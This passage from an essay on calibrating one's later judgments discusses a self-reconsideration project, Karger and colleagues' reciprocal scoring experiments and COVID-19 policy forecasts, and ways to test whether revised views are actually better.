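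Her verdicts were fairly stable once she had done the research. She spent three more hours on two of the claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, and her new estimates were close to the old ones. That makes her later view a reasonably reliable target, although a week is a short time and rereading the same notes may have led her to repeat her mistakes.

The random choice of claims is worth copying. The forecasters didn't know which claims Van Nostrand would research, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously. A learner could write forecasts about 30 framings and draw ten at random to reconsider properly a month later. This would cut the reconsidering by two-thirds and still give the learner a reason to forecast all 30 carefully.

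These results don't show whether the exercise would help with conceptual research. Van Nostrand could look up laws and trade figures, whereas someone reconsidering a definition of "agent" may have only more arguments to consider. She also made her forecasts only once, so we can't tell from the project whether practice would have improved them.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

If a learner's own later view is too easy to manipulate, they could forecast other people's views instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a method in which forecasters earn prizes for predicting the forecasts of people with good track records. They designed it for questions that will never have an answer, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

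They first tried it on ten questions that did have answers, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases on a date about four weeks away. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament), and the third could win only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

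| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Trying to match the panel worked about as well as trying to match the truth, though slightly worse on the second measure. That makes sense when the panel is accurate and everyone knows it. The result suggests that learners who try to predict their own later judgments will also do well if those judgments are good. But the study tested whether rewards made people try harder on one survey, and nobody practised.

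In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters to estimate American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each person's prize depended on how close they came to the other team's median. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

The teams' combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the real number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The teams could still have ranked the policies correctly, and later research supports some of their rankings, such as their low opinion of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But agreement between independent teams of experts didn't guarantee accuracy even on a question that could be checked within months, and if the question had been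 conceptual, no later count would have exposed the error.

Forecasters can also agree without thinking about the question. If three people all answer zero to a hard question, their answers match and they share the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious can prevent this, because the others then have to work out what that person will say. In a survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only about 15%.

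The method also discourages people from using an insight that others lack, which is a worse problem for conceptual research. Karger and colleagues reply that others will usually find it too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Their reply is reasonable for news articles and epidemiological models. But if each person has only a 1% chance of thinking of a new framing, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The learner would then usually score better by keeping quiet about the idea, although the training is meant to produce such ideas.

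Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose extending the method to judging how insightful an explanation is. Learners could practise this on existing arguments, where recognising a good point matters more than being the first to make it. When they judge their own framings, forecasting their later view at least doesn't penalise them for seeing something nobody else has.

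### When the later view is worse

All the scores for the exercise assume that the later view is the better one. Sometimes there is decent evidence for that. When Cooper rechecked her ratings of arguments, they moved closer to the average the raters reached after discussion. But people also revise their views because a topic has become fashionable or a mentor has been dismissive. Szegedy would have abandoned much of his best work if he had always moved towards his mentors' views.

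A learner who copies a mentor can do very well on both checks. Suppose they correctly predict that the mentor will like 70% of their framings, so they start each one at 0.7, then move to 1 if the mentor likes it and to 0 if not. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09 in 70% of cases and 0.7² = 0.49 in the rest, which averages 0.21. Uncertainty falls by 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 0.21. Their beliefs would be perfectly consistent and their forecasts perfectly calibrated even if the mentor decided by tossing a biased coin.

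Writing down the reason for each change helps a little. "A broken off-switch is a counterexample" is a reason somebody else can check, while "people don't talk about it that way any more" is a warning sign. But people are good at finding respectable reasons for changes they made on other grounds, so the learner's notes aren't enough.

A better test would borrow from the experiments on philosophers' intuitions. A learner could send each of 40 framings to two critics from rival schools, tossing a coin each time to decide who goes first. Because the learner hears from both critics about every framing, the order shouldn't affect their final views if the arguments are causing the revisions. If the learner usually sides with whoever spoke last, many of the revisions are due to the order rather than the arguments, and the learner shouldn't treat their later view as a standard.

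This test would miss any fashion that both critics share. To check for one, the learner could show the earlier and later versions to readers from outside the field, without saying which came first, and ask which states the problem better. The learner would first need to edit both versions to a similar length and polish, or readers might prefer the later one just because it is better written. If the readers chose the earlier version about half the time, a month of revision would have changed the learner's mind without noticeably improving the framing.
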